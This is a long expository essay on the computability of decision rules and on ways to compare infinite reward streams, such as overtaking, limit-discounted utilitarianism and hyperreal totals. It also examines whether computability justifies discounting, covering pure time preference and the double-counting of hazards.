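*Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response under Subgame-Perfect Equilibria* (2022) argues that a computable strategy with no computable best response matters only if it is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a self-interested player would otherwise have no reason to use it. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's after every possible history. Dargaj and Simonsen (2023), in *A complete characterization of infinitely repeated two-player games*, determine exactly which games have computable strategies with no computable best response when players care about average payoffs.

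If neither player knows the other's strategy, each must learn to predict an opponent who is also learning. Leike constructs a set of possible strategies that is large enough to include the agents' own strategies but still limit computable. His agents repeatedly pick a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by its current probability, and act as if it were true. When several such agents interact in any unknown computable world, their play converges to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy.

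### Computing a utility function from choices

So far, the agent has started with a utility function and used it to choose. Someone who observes only the agent's choices has to infer the utility function from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that a matching utility function exists if the agent's preferences satisfy their axioms, but it doesn't generally provide a way to compute that function.

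*A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* gives a condition under which a program can compute an agent's utility function. The condition uses simple gambles, which have finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and fractions as probabilities. For each simple gamble, a program must be able to list regions that together contain exactly the gambles the agent strictly prefers to it, and do the same for the gambles the agent considers strictly worse. If the agent's preferences also satisfy the usual axioms, a computable utility function represents them, and it is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

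The program can approximate utilities without detecting when the agent is indifferent. We assign a utility of 0 to a gamble $R$ and 1 to a better gamble $S$. To find the utility of a gamble $D$ between them, we compare it with mixtures that yield $S$ with probability $q$ and $R$ otherwise. The utility of $D$ is above $q$ if the agent prefers $D$ to the mixture, and below $q$ if the agent prefers the mixture. When the utility of $D$ is exactly 0.5, the comparison at $q = 0.5$ never ends. But if we run many comparisons in parallel, those at 0.495 and 0.505 will finish and narrow the utility to a range of 0.01.

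The paper proves the converse only for computably compact sets of outcomes. On such a set, ranking gambles by the expectation of any computable utility function produces preferences that satisfy the axioms and the computability condition. The paper leaves open whether the result holds without compactness. Some restriction is necessary, because on other sets a computable utility function can be unbounded, and gambles like the Pasadena game then have no expectation.

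In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild proves a similar result for beliefs, that an algorithm can compute numerical probabilities from judgements about which events are more likely than others. Leonard Savage's representation theorem guarantees that both probabilities and utilities exist if choices satisfy his axioms. The paper on utility leaves to future work whether the theorem has a computable version, in which a program could recover both from the choices alone.

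## Comparing infinite futures without discounting

If an agent gives every timestep the same weight, its total reward over an infinite future is usually not finite. A reward of 1 per timestep and a reward of 2 per timestep both add up to infinity. But to choose between two futures, the agent only needs to know which is better, and several methods can compare them without a finite total for either.

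These methods compare streams, which are endless lists with one reward for each timestep. If the agent is uncertain, each entry is the average reward at that step over all the worlds, so the agent averages over worlds before adding over time. In the earlier table of gains and losses, the stream is 0, 1, 0, 0, ..., although the agent's total reward is zero in every world. Unless stated otherwise, no reward in a stream exceeds some fixed size.

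### Long-run average reward

The simplest method takes the average of the first $n$ rewards and lets $n$ grow. A steady reward of 2 then beats a steady reward of 1. But a reward of 100 followed by zeros forever ties with zeros from the start, because the average over $n$ steps is $100/n$, which approaches 0. Even a large change to a finite stretch of the future doesn't affect the long-run average.

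Some streams have no long-run average. In a stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The method can't rank this stream against a constant stream of 0.5.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares the long-run average reward with the discounted value of the future as the agent ages. The discounted value at each step is the sum of the discounted rewards still to come, divided by the sum of the remaining weights. If this value converges as the agent ages, and the long-run average also exists, then the limit equals the average. This holds for any bounded rewards and any weights that have a finite sum and never increase.

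However, one limit can exist without the other:

| Rewards | Long-run average | Discounted value at later and later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 1/2 | With weights $\gamma^t$, alternates between $1/(1+\gamma)$ and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ |
| Runs of 1s and 0s with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 1/2 | With weights $\gamma^t$, swings between 0 and 1; with weights $1/(t(t+1))$, approaches 1/2 |
| Runs of 1s and 0s with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | None | With weights $1/(t(\ln t)^2)$, approaches 1/2 |

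The effective horizon explains the difference. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same, so once the runs are long enough, the agent gives little weight to anything beyond its current run. With weights of $1/(t(\ln t)^2)$, the horizon grows roughly with the square of the agent's age and covers more and more runs, even when each is twice as long as the last. With weights of $1/(t(t+1))$, the horizon grows in proportion to age, and Hutter proves that in this case either both limits exist or neither does.

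No program can find the long-run average just by reading the rewards, because the average doesn't depend on any finite number of initial rewards. Giving the agent a program that generates the rewards doesn't help. Suppose the reward is 0 until some program $P$ halts and 1 at every step from then on. The average is 1 if $P$ halts and 0 if it doesn't, so even a method that always estimated the average with an error below 1/2 would solve the halting problem. If we know that the average exists, it is limit computable, because the running averages converge to it.

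However, efficient algorithms can compute the best attainable average when the world has finitely many states and the agent can see them. If the states are hidden, no program can even approximate this average in every case. This follows from the previous section's result about reaching a goal, since we can give the agent a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the goal and 0 before.

But a program can approach the best average from below. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some strategy with finite memory comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. A program can list all such strategies, compute the average reward of each, and keep the highest so far. If the agent gets no information at all, a sequence of actions that eventually repeats can come equally close. It is surprising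 that finite memory is enough, because for some other goals in worlds with hidden states, every strategy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0 even though one with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best discounted total, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, also converges to the best average. But as in the halting-payoff example, a program can't in general determine when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

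*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) gives a condition that removes this obstacle. Whenever an action leads to a new state, there must be a positive chance that the agent's next observation identifies that state with certainty. An example is a sensor that sometimes fails to report but is never wrong. A program can then approximate the best average in exponential time. The problem is EXPTIME-complete and remains so for any fixed error below 1/2.

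### Adding without discounting

The undiscounted total can be finite, for instance when a robot incurs a cost at each step only until it reaches a goal. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) considers an agent that can't see its state and must reach the goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. If every step costs at least 1, a program can approximate this lowest cost. This is possible because a strategy with an expected cost of $C$ has a probability of at most $C/n$ of not having reached the goal after $n$ steps, and the paper gives a computable upper limit on the lowest cost.

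If some steps can yield a gain, no program can approximate the lowest cost in every case. The proof uses the probabilistic automata from the previous section. The agent enters a string of symbols, gains 1 if the automaton accepts it and loses 1 if not, and can then play again or stop. All its other gains and losses cancel. If some string has an acceptance probability above 1/2, the agent can make its expected profit as large as it likes by playing often enough. Otherwise it does best to stop immediately. No program can always determine which is true.

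When the totals are infinite, we can still compare them as they grow. In 1928, Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount the utility of later generations, and instead added up how far each moment fell short of the best attainable level. In 1965, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed comparing running totals directly, which became known as the overtaking criterion. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) attributes to von Weizsäcker a version in which one stream is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never lower than the other's.

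Unlike the long-run average, this rule ranks 100, 0, 0, ... above 0, 0, 0, .... Comparing 1, 0, 1, 0, ... with 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is harder. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, ... for the first stream and 0, 1, 1, 2, ... for the second, so the first is ahead after every odd number of steps and tied after every even number. Von Weizsäcker's version of the rule therefore ranks the first stream higher. A stricter version, which requires the better stream to be ahead at every step from some point on, leaves this pair unranked.

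Neither version ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, ... against 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., because the first stream's running total is alternately 0.5 ahead and 0.5 behind. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, shows that an agent can face such a choice in a world with only three states and no randomness. The agent's first action determines its first reward and which of two states it enters. After that, it alternates between those two states whatever it does. One first action leads to the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and the other to $c$, 2, 0, 2, .... If $c$ is strictly between 0 and 2, the agent has no best policy under the overtaking criterion.

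The criterion can also rank one stream above another when both have the same sum. The streams 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... and 0, 1/2, 1/4, ... both add up to 1, but the running total of the first is always higher, so the first counts as better. A 1967 variant by David Gale only requires that any shortfall in the running total shrink to zero, so it ranks the two streams as equal.

For arbitrary computable streams, applying the overtaking criterion is harder than solving the halting problem. To see why, suppose we run a program $Q$ on all its inputs in parallel. Each time $Q$ halts on another input, we add a reward of 1 to the second stream and, one step later, a reward of 1 to the first. The first stream's total is therefore lower for one step after each halt, so the first stream is at least as good as the second exactly when $Q$ halts on only finitely many inputs. Whether $Q$ does so is the $\Sigma_2$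 question used as an example in the first section.

If both streams eventually repeat and we know the repeating parts, we can easily compare them by adding up their differences over a block of steps after which both patterns start again. If the sum isn't zero, its sign determines which stream is better. If it is zero, the gap between the running totals repeats forever, so we only need to check the gap over one block.

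### The limit as discounting vanishes

We can rank more pairs if we first discount the difference between two streams and then let the discount factor approach 1. Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's limit-discounted utilitarianism (LDU), a stream $x$ is at least as good as a stream $y$ if

$$\liminf_{\gamma \to 1} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,(x_t - y_t) \ge 0.$$

The lower limit is the lowest level to which the sum keeps returning as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the sum converges, the lower limit equals its limit.

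For 1, 0, 1, 0, ... against 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the discounted difference is

$$1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

The discounted value of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... exceeds that of 0, 1, 0, 1, ... by 0.526 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and by 0.5025 at 0.99, and the difference tends to 1/2. Under LDU, the first stream is therefore better by the equivalent of one extra reward of 1/2. Replacing the initial 0 in the second stream with a reward $c$ changes the limit to $1/2 - c$, so LDU ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... as equally good, although the overtaking criterion can't compare them.

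We can reach the value of 1/2 without discounting. Suppose that delaying 1, 0, 1, 0, ... by one step and putting a reward $c$ in front makes it neither better nor worse. Doing this twice should then also leave it equally good. But $c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, \dots$ differs from the original stream only in its first two rewards, which add up to $2c$ instead of 1, so $c$ must be 1/2, the stream's average reward. Jonsson and Voorneveld generalize this to the principle that the right compensation for delaying a stream by one step is its long-run average, if it has one.

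They prove that, for a large class of pairs of streams, LDU is the only ranking that satisfies this principle and two others. One, which economists call Strong Pareto, is that improving any reward makes a stream better. The other is that adding the same rewards to both streams doesn't change which is better. The class contains every pair whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats.

LDU ignores some differences between reward streams. Suppose one stream gives a reward of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and another gives the same rewards one step later. The first stream's total is never behind the second's and is ahead infinitely often. But the first stream's long-run average reward per step is 0, so LDU ranks the two streams equally despite the delay.

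David Blackwell studied a closely related idea for policies in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every $\gamma$ above some threshold below 1. A Blackwell-optimal agent is still slightly impatient. It takes a reward of 1 now over the same reward one step later because the discounted difference, $1-\gamma$, is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1. Under LDU the two are equal because this difference tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

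### Why finite worlds are manageable

Blackwell proved that in a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and finitely many actions, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is Blackwell optimal. If the world's rewards and probabilities are fractions, a program can find one. The discounted total of any such policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, which the program can get by solving linear equations. In the previous section's hill example, resting forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and climbing until the agent reaches the top is worth $2\gamma/((1-\gamma)(2-\gamma))$. The advantage of climbing is

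$$\frac{3\gamma - 2}{(1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)}.$$

This is positive for every $\gamma$ between 2/3 and 1, so climbing is Blackwell optimal. In general, the difference between two such ratios changes sign only finitely many times, so a program can find the last change before 1 instead of guessing when $\gamma$ is close enough. A world with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ policies, far too many to compare this way, but there are algorithms that improve a policy step by step instead.

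While the agent is trying to climb the hill, the expected rewards are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Jonsson notes that the stream of expected rewards from any policy of this kind is the sum of a repeating pattern and a remainder with a finite total. LDU can therefore compare any two such streams.

He also proves that, in such worlds, if a policy is the best of those that depend only on the current state under some ranking that satisfies certain axioms, it is also one of the best under LDU. The axioms require that every improvement count, that swapping the rewards at two steps make no difference, and that the ranking agree with finite comparisons when these all favor the same stream of rewards from some step on. The order of two streams must also stay the same when the same rewards are added to both, or when both are delayed and the same reward is put in front.

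The LessWrong post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* explains LDU with the example 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and argues that worlds with finitely many states may be all we need in practice, because a person has finitely many neurons and so can plausibly be in only finitely many states during any interval of time. The post acknowledges that the model keeps the payoff of each state fixed, while we may learn, for example, that insects are more conscious than we thought. The model also doesn't fit an agent that averages over every computable world, because that agent considers worlds with no limit on the number of states.

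The author hoped someone would eventually show that LDU, or a similarly intuitive algorithm, can compare any two computable streams. An example in Jonsson and Voorneveld's paper shows that LDU can't. The example is a stream whose running total is 0 from step $k!$ until just before step $2k!$, for every $k \geq 1$, and 1 at all other times. After the first few steps, the agent loses 1 at step 6 and regains it at step 12, loses it at step 24 and regains it at step 48, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted total keeps swinging between about 0.75 and 1. LDU therefore can't compare this stream with a single reward of 0.9 followed by zeros, although both are computable with a short program.

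No other algorithm that satisfies Strong Pareto can compare all computable streams either. As in the previous section's example of a tie, let one stream have utility 0 at every step, and let the other have utility 1 at the step when some program $P$ halts and 0 at all others. Under Strong Pareto, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when $P$ never halts, so an algorithm that could compare every such pair would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

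### Infinite numbers as totals

Another approach gives each stream a total but allows that total to be infinite. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Sequences of real numbers represent hyperreals, and Ord defines a stream's total as the hyperreal that its sequence of running totals represents. He writes $\omega$ for the number that 1, 2, 3, ... represents, so 1 + 1 + 1 + ... is exactly $\omega$.

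| Rewards | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, ... | 1, 2, 3, ... | $\omega$ |
| 0, 1, 1, ... | 0, 1, 2, ... | $\omega - 1$ |
| 2, 2, 2, ... | 2, 4, 6, ... | $2\omega$ |
| 1, 3, 5, ... | 1, 4, 9, ... | $\omega^2$ |
| 1 at the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th, ... places, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, ... | $\sqrt{\omega}$, rounded down |

Like the long-run average, these totals distinguish a constant reward of 2 from a constant reward of 1, but they also change if a single reward is missing. We can do ordinary arithmetic with them, so a one-half chance of $\omega$ is worth $\omega/2$.

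The total depends on the order and spacing of rewards, though. Delaying 1, 1, 1, ... by one step reduces the total from $\omega$ to $\omega - 1$, and putting ever longer gaps between the rewards can make it infinitely smaller than $\omega$. Ord applies this to the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that a civilization could live forever on finite energy by hibernating for exponentially longer periods. The civilization would have infinitely many years of experience, but the total value of those years would be only about $\log \omega$.

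If every improvement counts, a rule must be at least partly sensitive to order. Changing the first 0 in 1, 0, 1, 0, ... to a 1 makes the stream better. But the new stream still contains infinitely many 1s and 0s, so we can rearrange it into the original. A rule that ignored all rearrangements would have to treat the two streams as equal. Ord's totals, like LDU and von Weizsäcker's version of overtaking, ignore only rearrangements that move finitely many rewards.

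The method also treats two sequences as representing the same number if they agree at a "large" set of places. Any set that leaves out only finitely many places is large. If a set and its complement are both infinite, we must choose which of the two is large, and the choices must be consistent with one another. The resulting collection of large sets is called a free ultrafilter.

For 1, 0, 1, 0, ... against 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the difference between the running totals is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... This sequence equals 1 if the set of odd places is large under the chosen ultrafilter, and 0 if the set of even places is large. The mathematics favours neither answer. Ord therefore accepts only claims that hold for every ultrafilter, and here the first stream is at least as good as the second but not definitely better. He suggests that one might average over all ultrafilters, which would presumably give 1/2,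 as LDU does, but he grants that such an average is difficult to define.

When the running totals follow a simple formula, as in the table, we can calculate the hyperreal total by replacing the number of steps with $\omega$. But if the total depends on the ultrafilter, we can't calculate it, because no finite description specifies an ultrafilter. If we accept only claims that hold for all ultrafilters, one stream has a higher total than another exactly when it is better under the strict overtaking criterion. The method then assigns values to streams, but it doesn't rank any pairs that the overtaking criterion leaves unranked, and it is no easier to apply to arbitrary computable streams.

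Adding over both worlds and time creates a further problem. A stream that yielded $\omega$ at every step should be worth $\omega \times \omega = \omega^2$. But the stream 1, 3, 5, ... has the same total, even though it is worse at every step. Ord recognizes that simply nesting one hyperreal sum inside another leads to this conflict, and he leaves it unresolved.

The methods give different answers even for very simple pairs:

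| First stream and second stream | Average | Overtaking (von Weizsäcker) | LDU | Slight discounting (Blackwell) | Hyperreal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, ... and 0, 0, 0, ... | Equal | First | First | First | 100 |
| 1, 0, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, ... | Equal | Equal | Equal | First | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... | Equal | First | First | First | 1 or 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0.5, 1, 0, 1, ... | Equal | Unranked | Equal | First | 0.5 or −0.5 |

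### What no ranking can achieve

Two requirements have come up repeatedly, Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Finite Anonymity requires that swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous function that assigns every stream a real number can satisfy both requirements. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no discontinuous function can either.

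We can show this using only rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose some function assigns every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. List all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number $r$ between 0 and 1, let $x(r)$ be the stream whose $n$th reward is 1 if the $n$th fraction is less than $r$, and 0 otherwise. Let $y(r)$ be the same stream with one 0 changed to a 1, so $y(r)$ is better than $x(r)$.

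Take any $s$ greater than $r$. There are infinitely many fractions between $r$ and $s$, so $x(s)$ has infinitely many 1s in places where $x(r)$ has 0s. We can move the extra 1 in $y(r)$ to one of these places by swapping two rewards, which doesn't change the stream's value. Then $x(s)$ has a 1 everywhere the rearranged stream does, and infinitely many more, so $x(s)$ is better than $y(r)$.

The interval between the values of $x(r)$ and $y(r)$ therefore lies entirely below the interval for any larger $s$, so each real number between 0 and 1 has a separate interval. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. That is impossible, because we can list all the fractions but not all of those real numbers.

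This proof rules out real-number values but not a ranking. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some rankings compare every pair of streams and satisfy both requirements. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that no proof can avoid the axiom. Lauwers did this by deriving from any such ranking a non-Ramsey set, which mathematicians can't construct explicitly. It amounts to a way of colouring every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue so that each of these sets has infinite subsets of both colours. According to Jonsson, nobody can explicitly define a complete ranking of this kind even for streams of 0s and 1s.

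This is a stronger limitation than uncomputability. The number $K$ from the first section has an exact definition and the overtaking criterion has a one-line definition, though no program can compute $K$ or apply the criterion to all computable streams. For a complete ranking of all streams, we can't even state the rule that a program would have to follow.

If we consider only computable streams, we can explicitly define a complete ranking, but no program can apply it. These streams are countable, so we can list all pairs of them. We start with the comparisons that follow from Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, then go through the list one pair at a time. Whenever a pair is still unranked, we rank the stream with the earlier program higher and add every comparison that follows from this. Since the resulting ranking covers only countably many streams, we can even represent it with real numbers.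 The earlier argument about a reward of 1 when $P$ halts shows why no program can apply it. The ranking also settles many pairs by the order of the programs, which is no reason to prefer one future to another.

The theorems about complete rankings don't apply to incomplete ones. Overtaking and LDU have explicit definitions and satisfy both requirements, but they leave some pairs of streams unranked, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between those. Jonsson mentions a rule common in studies of economic growth, which allows any policy as long as no other is better.

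But an agent that applies this rule separately to each choice can end up worse off. Suppose it uses the overtaking criterion and has the stream 0.9, 1, 0, 1, 0, .... It may exchange this for 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., since neither is better, and then exchange that for 0.1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., for the same reason. The agent has then given up 0.8 and gained nothing. LDU prevents this loss because it ranks all three streams, but an agent that uses LDU can lose in the same way with the stream whose discounted total never settles. It can exchange a single reward of 0.95 for that stream, and then exchange the stream for a single reward of 0.8.

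## Whether computability is a reason to discount

When no program can compute an agent's undiscounted total, a program can often compute a discounted one. This suggests an argument for discounting:

1. An agent needs a decision rule that it can use.
2. Over an infinite future, the undiscounted total may not exist, or no program may be able to compute it.
3. Discounting gives the agent a total that exists and that a program can compute.
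4. Therefore, the agent should discount.

It is reasonable to demand that the procedure an agent follows be usable, but less plausible to demand this of the standard for what makes an action best. Nobody can work out the best move in most chess positions, but that doesn't make some easier move the best one. Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, made the milder claim that the problem of optimal growth is too unfamiliar for anyone to choose a principle before knowing what each one recommends. That claim allows us to reject a principle because its recommendations are bad, but gives us no reason to reject one because they are hard to compute.

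Undiscounted totals can be undefined or uncomputable, but an agent only needs to know how two actions differ. If both lead to the same average rewards from step 1,000 onwards, the agent can add up the differences in average reward over the first 1,000 steps and ignore the rest, even if both totals are infinite.

Discounting also solves only part of the problem. It fails if rewards are unbounded across worlds, and it doesn't make the universal prior computable. It also isn't the only option, because a known minimum hazard of ending gives the agent a tail bound too.

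Even if discounting were the only way to get a computable total, it wouldn't follow that the agent should care about the discounted total, which is a different quantity from the undiscounted one. In the example with payoffs on halting, the discounted total was below 0.49 and the undiscounted total was above 0.64.

The discount needed to make the sum finite can also depend on facts that seem morally irrelevant. Koopmans found that he could treat generations equally in his growth model only by comparing welfare per head. If he weighted each generation by its size, he had to discount if the population grew indefinitely. If welfare per head is constant and the population grows by 1% a year, the weight on each person's welfare must eventually shrink by more than 1% a year, and by more than 2% if the population grows by 2%. Faster population growth would then be a reason to care less about each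 person born later, which is hard to defend as a moral view.

### Three meanings of discounting

People use the word "discounting" for three different things:

| Meaning | What it changes | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Caring less about later welfare | The value of a reward that is certain to arrive | A judgement about what matters |
| Allowing for the chance that the future doesn't arrive | The probability of getting the reward | Evidence about hazards |
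| Cutting off a calculation at a tolerated error | Only the accuracy of the answer | A tail bound |

Economists call the first of these pure time preference. A weight of $0.99^t$ can express either pure time preference or a 1% hazard per step. If the agent learns that a reward is certain to arrive, it gives the reward full weight if it was discounting only for the hazard, but still gives it less if it has pure time preference.

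Computability is a reason to cut off a calculation, because a usable rule needs a finite calculation with a known error. But the agent must already have a tail bound, which limits how much welfare after the cutoff could change the result. If its evidence and values don't provide one, the agent can get one by giving later welfare less weight, but that changes its values to suit its calculations. Computability also isn't evidence about whether the future will arrive.

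Discount rates on money add a further complication. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, gives the standard formula

$$\text{discount rate} = \rho + \theta g,$$

where $\rho$ is the rate of pure time preference, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With $\theta = 1.5$ and growth of 2% a year, the rate is 3% even if $\rho$ is zero. This is a discount on goods, because an extra dollar does less for someone richer. It gives no reason to discount welfare itself. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the disputes about both parts of the formula. In *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change*, Christian Tarsney argues that discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the considerations they are meant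 to represent.

### Counting uncertainty twice

If an agent's probabilities already include the chance that the world ends, discounting for that chance counts it twice. With a 1% chance of the world ending at each step and a reward of 1 at every step until then, the expected total is 100. Discounting by $0.99^t$ as well cuts it to about 50, as if the chance of ending were almost 2% per step.

The objection fails when the model leaves something out. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* argues that it is rational to discount future utility to account for outcomes outside the model. A climate model might cover warming and economic growth but ignore nuclear war and asteroids. If the total hazard is 0.5% a year and the model already includes 0.3%, multiplying by $0.998^t$ accounts for the remaining 0.2%. Multiplying by $0.995^t$ would count the 0.3% twice.

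This correction assumes that the omitted events would make the later reward worthless, but some could make it more valuable. A seed bank, for example, might matter most after a nuclear war that the model omits. An agent that averages over every computable world needs the correction less, because its probabilities already cover any computable disaster.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) defend a form of utilitarianism that treats everyone's welfare equally and discounts only for extinction. Their approach requires each person's utility to be bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live to be finite. This discounting has a justification that doesn't depend on convenience, but the expected number of people may still be infinite if the risk of extinction declines over time or could be arbitrarily low.

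### Checking whether the discount decides

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 100 at step 500, and it uses $\gamma = 0.99$ because this makes its sums easy to compute. The choice depends on that number:

| $\gamma$ | Present value of 100 at step 500 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.004 | 1 now |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 1 now |
| 0.995 | 8.2 | 100 later |
| 0.999 | 60.6 | 100 later |
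| 1 | 100 | 100 later |

To find the flip point, we solve $100\gamma^{500} = 1$, which gives $\gamma = 100^{-1/500}$, or about 0.9908. A program can compute the discounted values on both sides of this point, so computability gives no reason to choose one side over the other. Evidence about hazards missing from the agent's probabilities could give one. If they leave out a hazard of 0.5% per step, the agent should use 0.995 and wait, but if they leave out a hazard of 2% per step, it should use 0.98 and take the reward now.

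If there is no such reason, the discount determines the choice without justification. This example doesn't need a discount, because comparing 1 with 100 involves no infinite sum. The agent adopted $\gamma = 0.99$ to handle endless futures, but the discount also changes its choice between two single rewards.

Sometimes we have a reason to discount but can't make it precise enough to settle the choice. If each step is a year, the flip point corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.92%. Arrow tentatively suggests a pure time preference of about 1%, which favours taking the reward now, while 0.9% would favour waiting. Few ethical arguments could distinguish between these rates. Arrow doubts that any reasoning can separate 4% from 5%, although a benefit of 1 unit fifty years from now is worth 0.14 today at the lower rate and only 0.08 at the higher one.

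We should test a whole range of values, because a choice can flip more than once. Suppose a project costs 4 now, yields 13 at step 100 and costs 10 at step 200. Its value is

$$-4 + 13\gamma^{100} - 10\gamma^{200},$$

which is positive only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.9931 and 0.9978. Someone who tried only 0.99 and 0.999 would find the project worthless both times and might wrongly conclude that the discount doesn't matter.

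Discounting can also be harmful when there is no flip point near 1. The gamble in the earlier table of gains and losses is worth nearly 1 with very slight discounting but 0 without it, so only an agent that didn't discount would exchange it for a sure reward of 0.5. The check therefore has to include the undiscounted comparison, where there is one.

### The case against pure time preference

An agent could justify discounting without appealing to convenience by arguing that later welfare matters less. Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree that it doesn't. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from a universal point of view, when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey blamed discounting on a weak imagination, and the economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression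 for rapacity".

Arrow explains the principle behind these remarks, which is that a moral judgement may treat people differently only because of morally relevant properties. Date of birth doesn't seem to be one. If later people will be richer, that is relevant, but the growth term in the discount rate formula already accounts for it.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit ask us to imagine dying young of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At any constant positive discount rate, her dessert would matter more than a life if enough time separated the two. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* discusses harms such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today would count for more than 39 billion deaths in 500 years.

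 At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today would count for more than 39 billion deaths in 500 years.

### Saving too much

Arrow accepts that this case is powerful but rejects its conclusion because of an argument from Koopmans. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small benefit to every later generation forever. Without pure time preference, the endless gains always outweigh the first generation's finite loss, so it should keep investing more until it has given up its entire income.

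Arrow finds this unacceptable, and he gets a similar result when every generation can invest. Ramsey had shown that the best share of income to save is $1/\theta$ in a simple model where output is proportional to capital. Arrow cites estimates of $\theta$ of 1.5 or less, which imply saving at least two thirds of income. Ramsey himself thought his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concludes that pure time preference must be positive.

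The figure of two thirds depends on the model, which has no technological progress, so later generations get richer only if earlier ones save. With $\theta = 4$, the same formula gives 25%. A more direct answer to excessive demands is to limit how much morality can require of any generation. Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit because it also applies when the sacrifice is tiny. At 1% a year, a harm in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 of the same harm today, so we could refuse to make a trivial sacrifice to prevent a far greater harm.

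Koopmans didn't regard his results as a moral defence of impatience. Arrow quotes him as expressing an ethical preference for neutrality between generations. According to Hammond and Stern, he meant his argument to apply to a single consumer rather than an ethical planner.

### Caring more about one's own generation

Arrow also offers a defence based on agent-relative ethics, which allows people to give extra weight to themselves or to those close to them. Each generation gives full weight to its own welfare and less weight to that of later generations, weighting at least the distant ones equally. Each controls only its own saving, so it must predict what the next generation will do with its inheritance. Under some assumptions about utility, the generations save as much as they would with a constant discount rate, even though none of them discounts that way.

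Giving every later generation the same reduced weight may justify saving less, but it doesn't make the infinite sum finite. If that weight is 0.1, an endless benefit still has infinite value, so the first generation in Arrow's first example should still give up almost everything.

Mogensen defends pure time preference as partiality towards people more closely related to us. He answers two objections from Parfit, one of which is that such partiality gives us no reason to discount grave harms. For example, being allowed to spend more on our own children's education than on strangers' doesn't entitle us to poison strangers.

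Whether kinship could make the sum finite depends on how we measure it. If we used genetic relatedness, and a person had two children, four grandchildren and so on, each generation of descendants would be twice as large as the last but half as closely related to that person. Every generation would have the same total weight, so the sum would still be infinite.

### Ideals that nobody can use

Someone may reply that an ideal can't guide action if no agent can follow it. Leike and Hutter's demand that an ideal be at least limit computable is a version of this view. This objection gives us a reason to look for a second rule that we can follow, but we still have to explain why that rule should be discounted utility.

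Computability might be a reason to discount because a discounted total approximates the undiscounted one. But if programs can compute the discounted totals but not the undiscounted ones, as with the payoffs on halting, no program can take any error we choose and find a discount factor guaranteed to bring the two totals within it.

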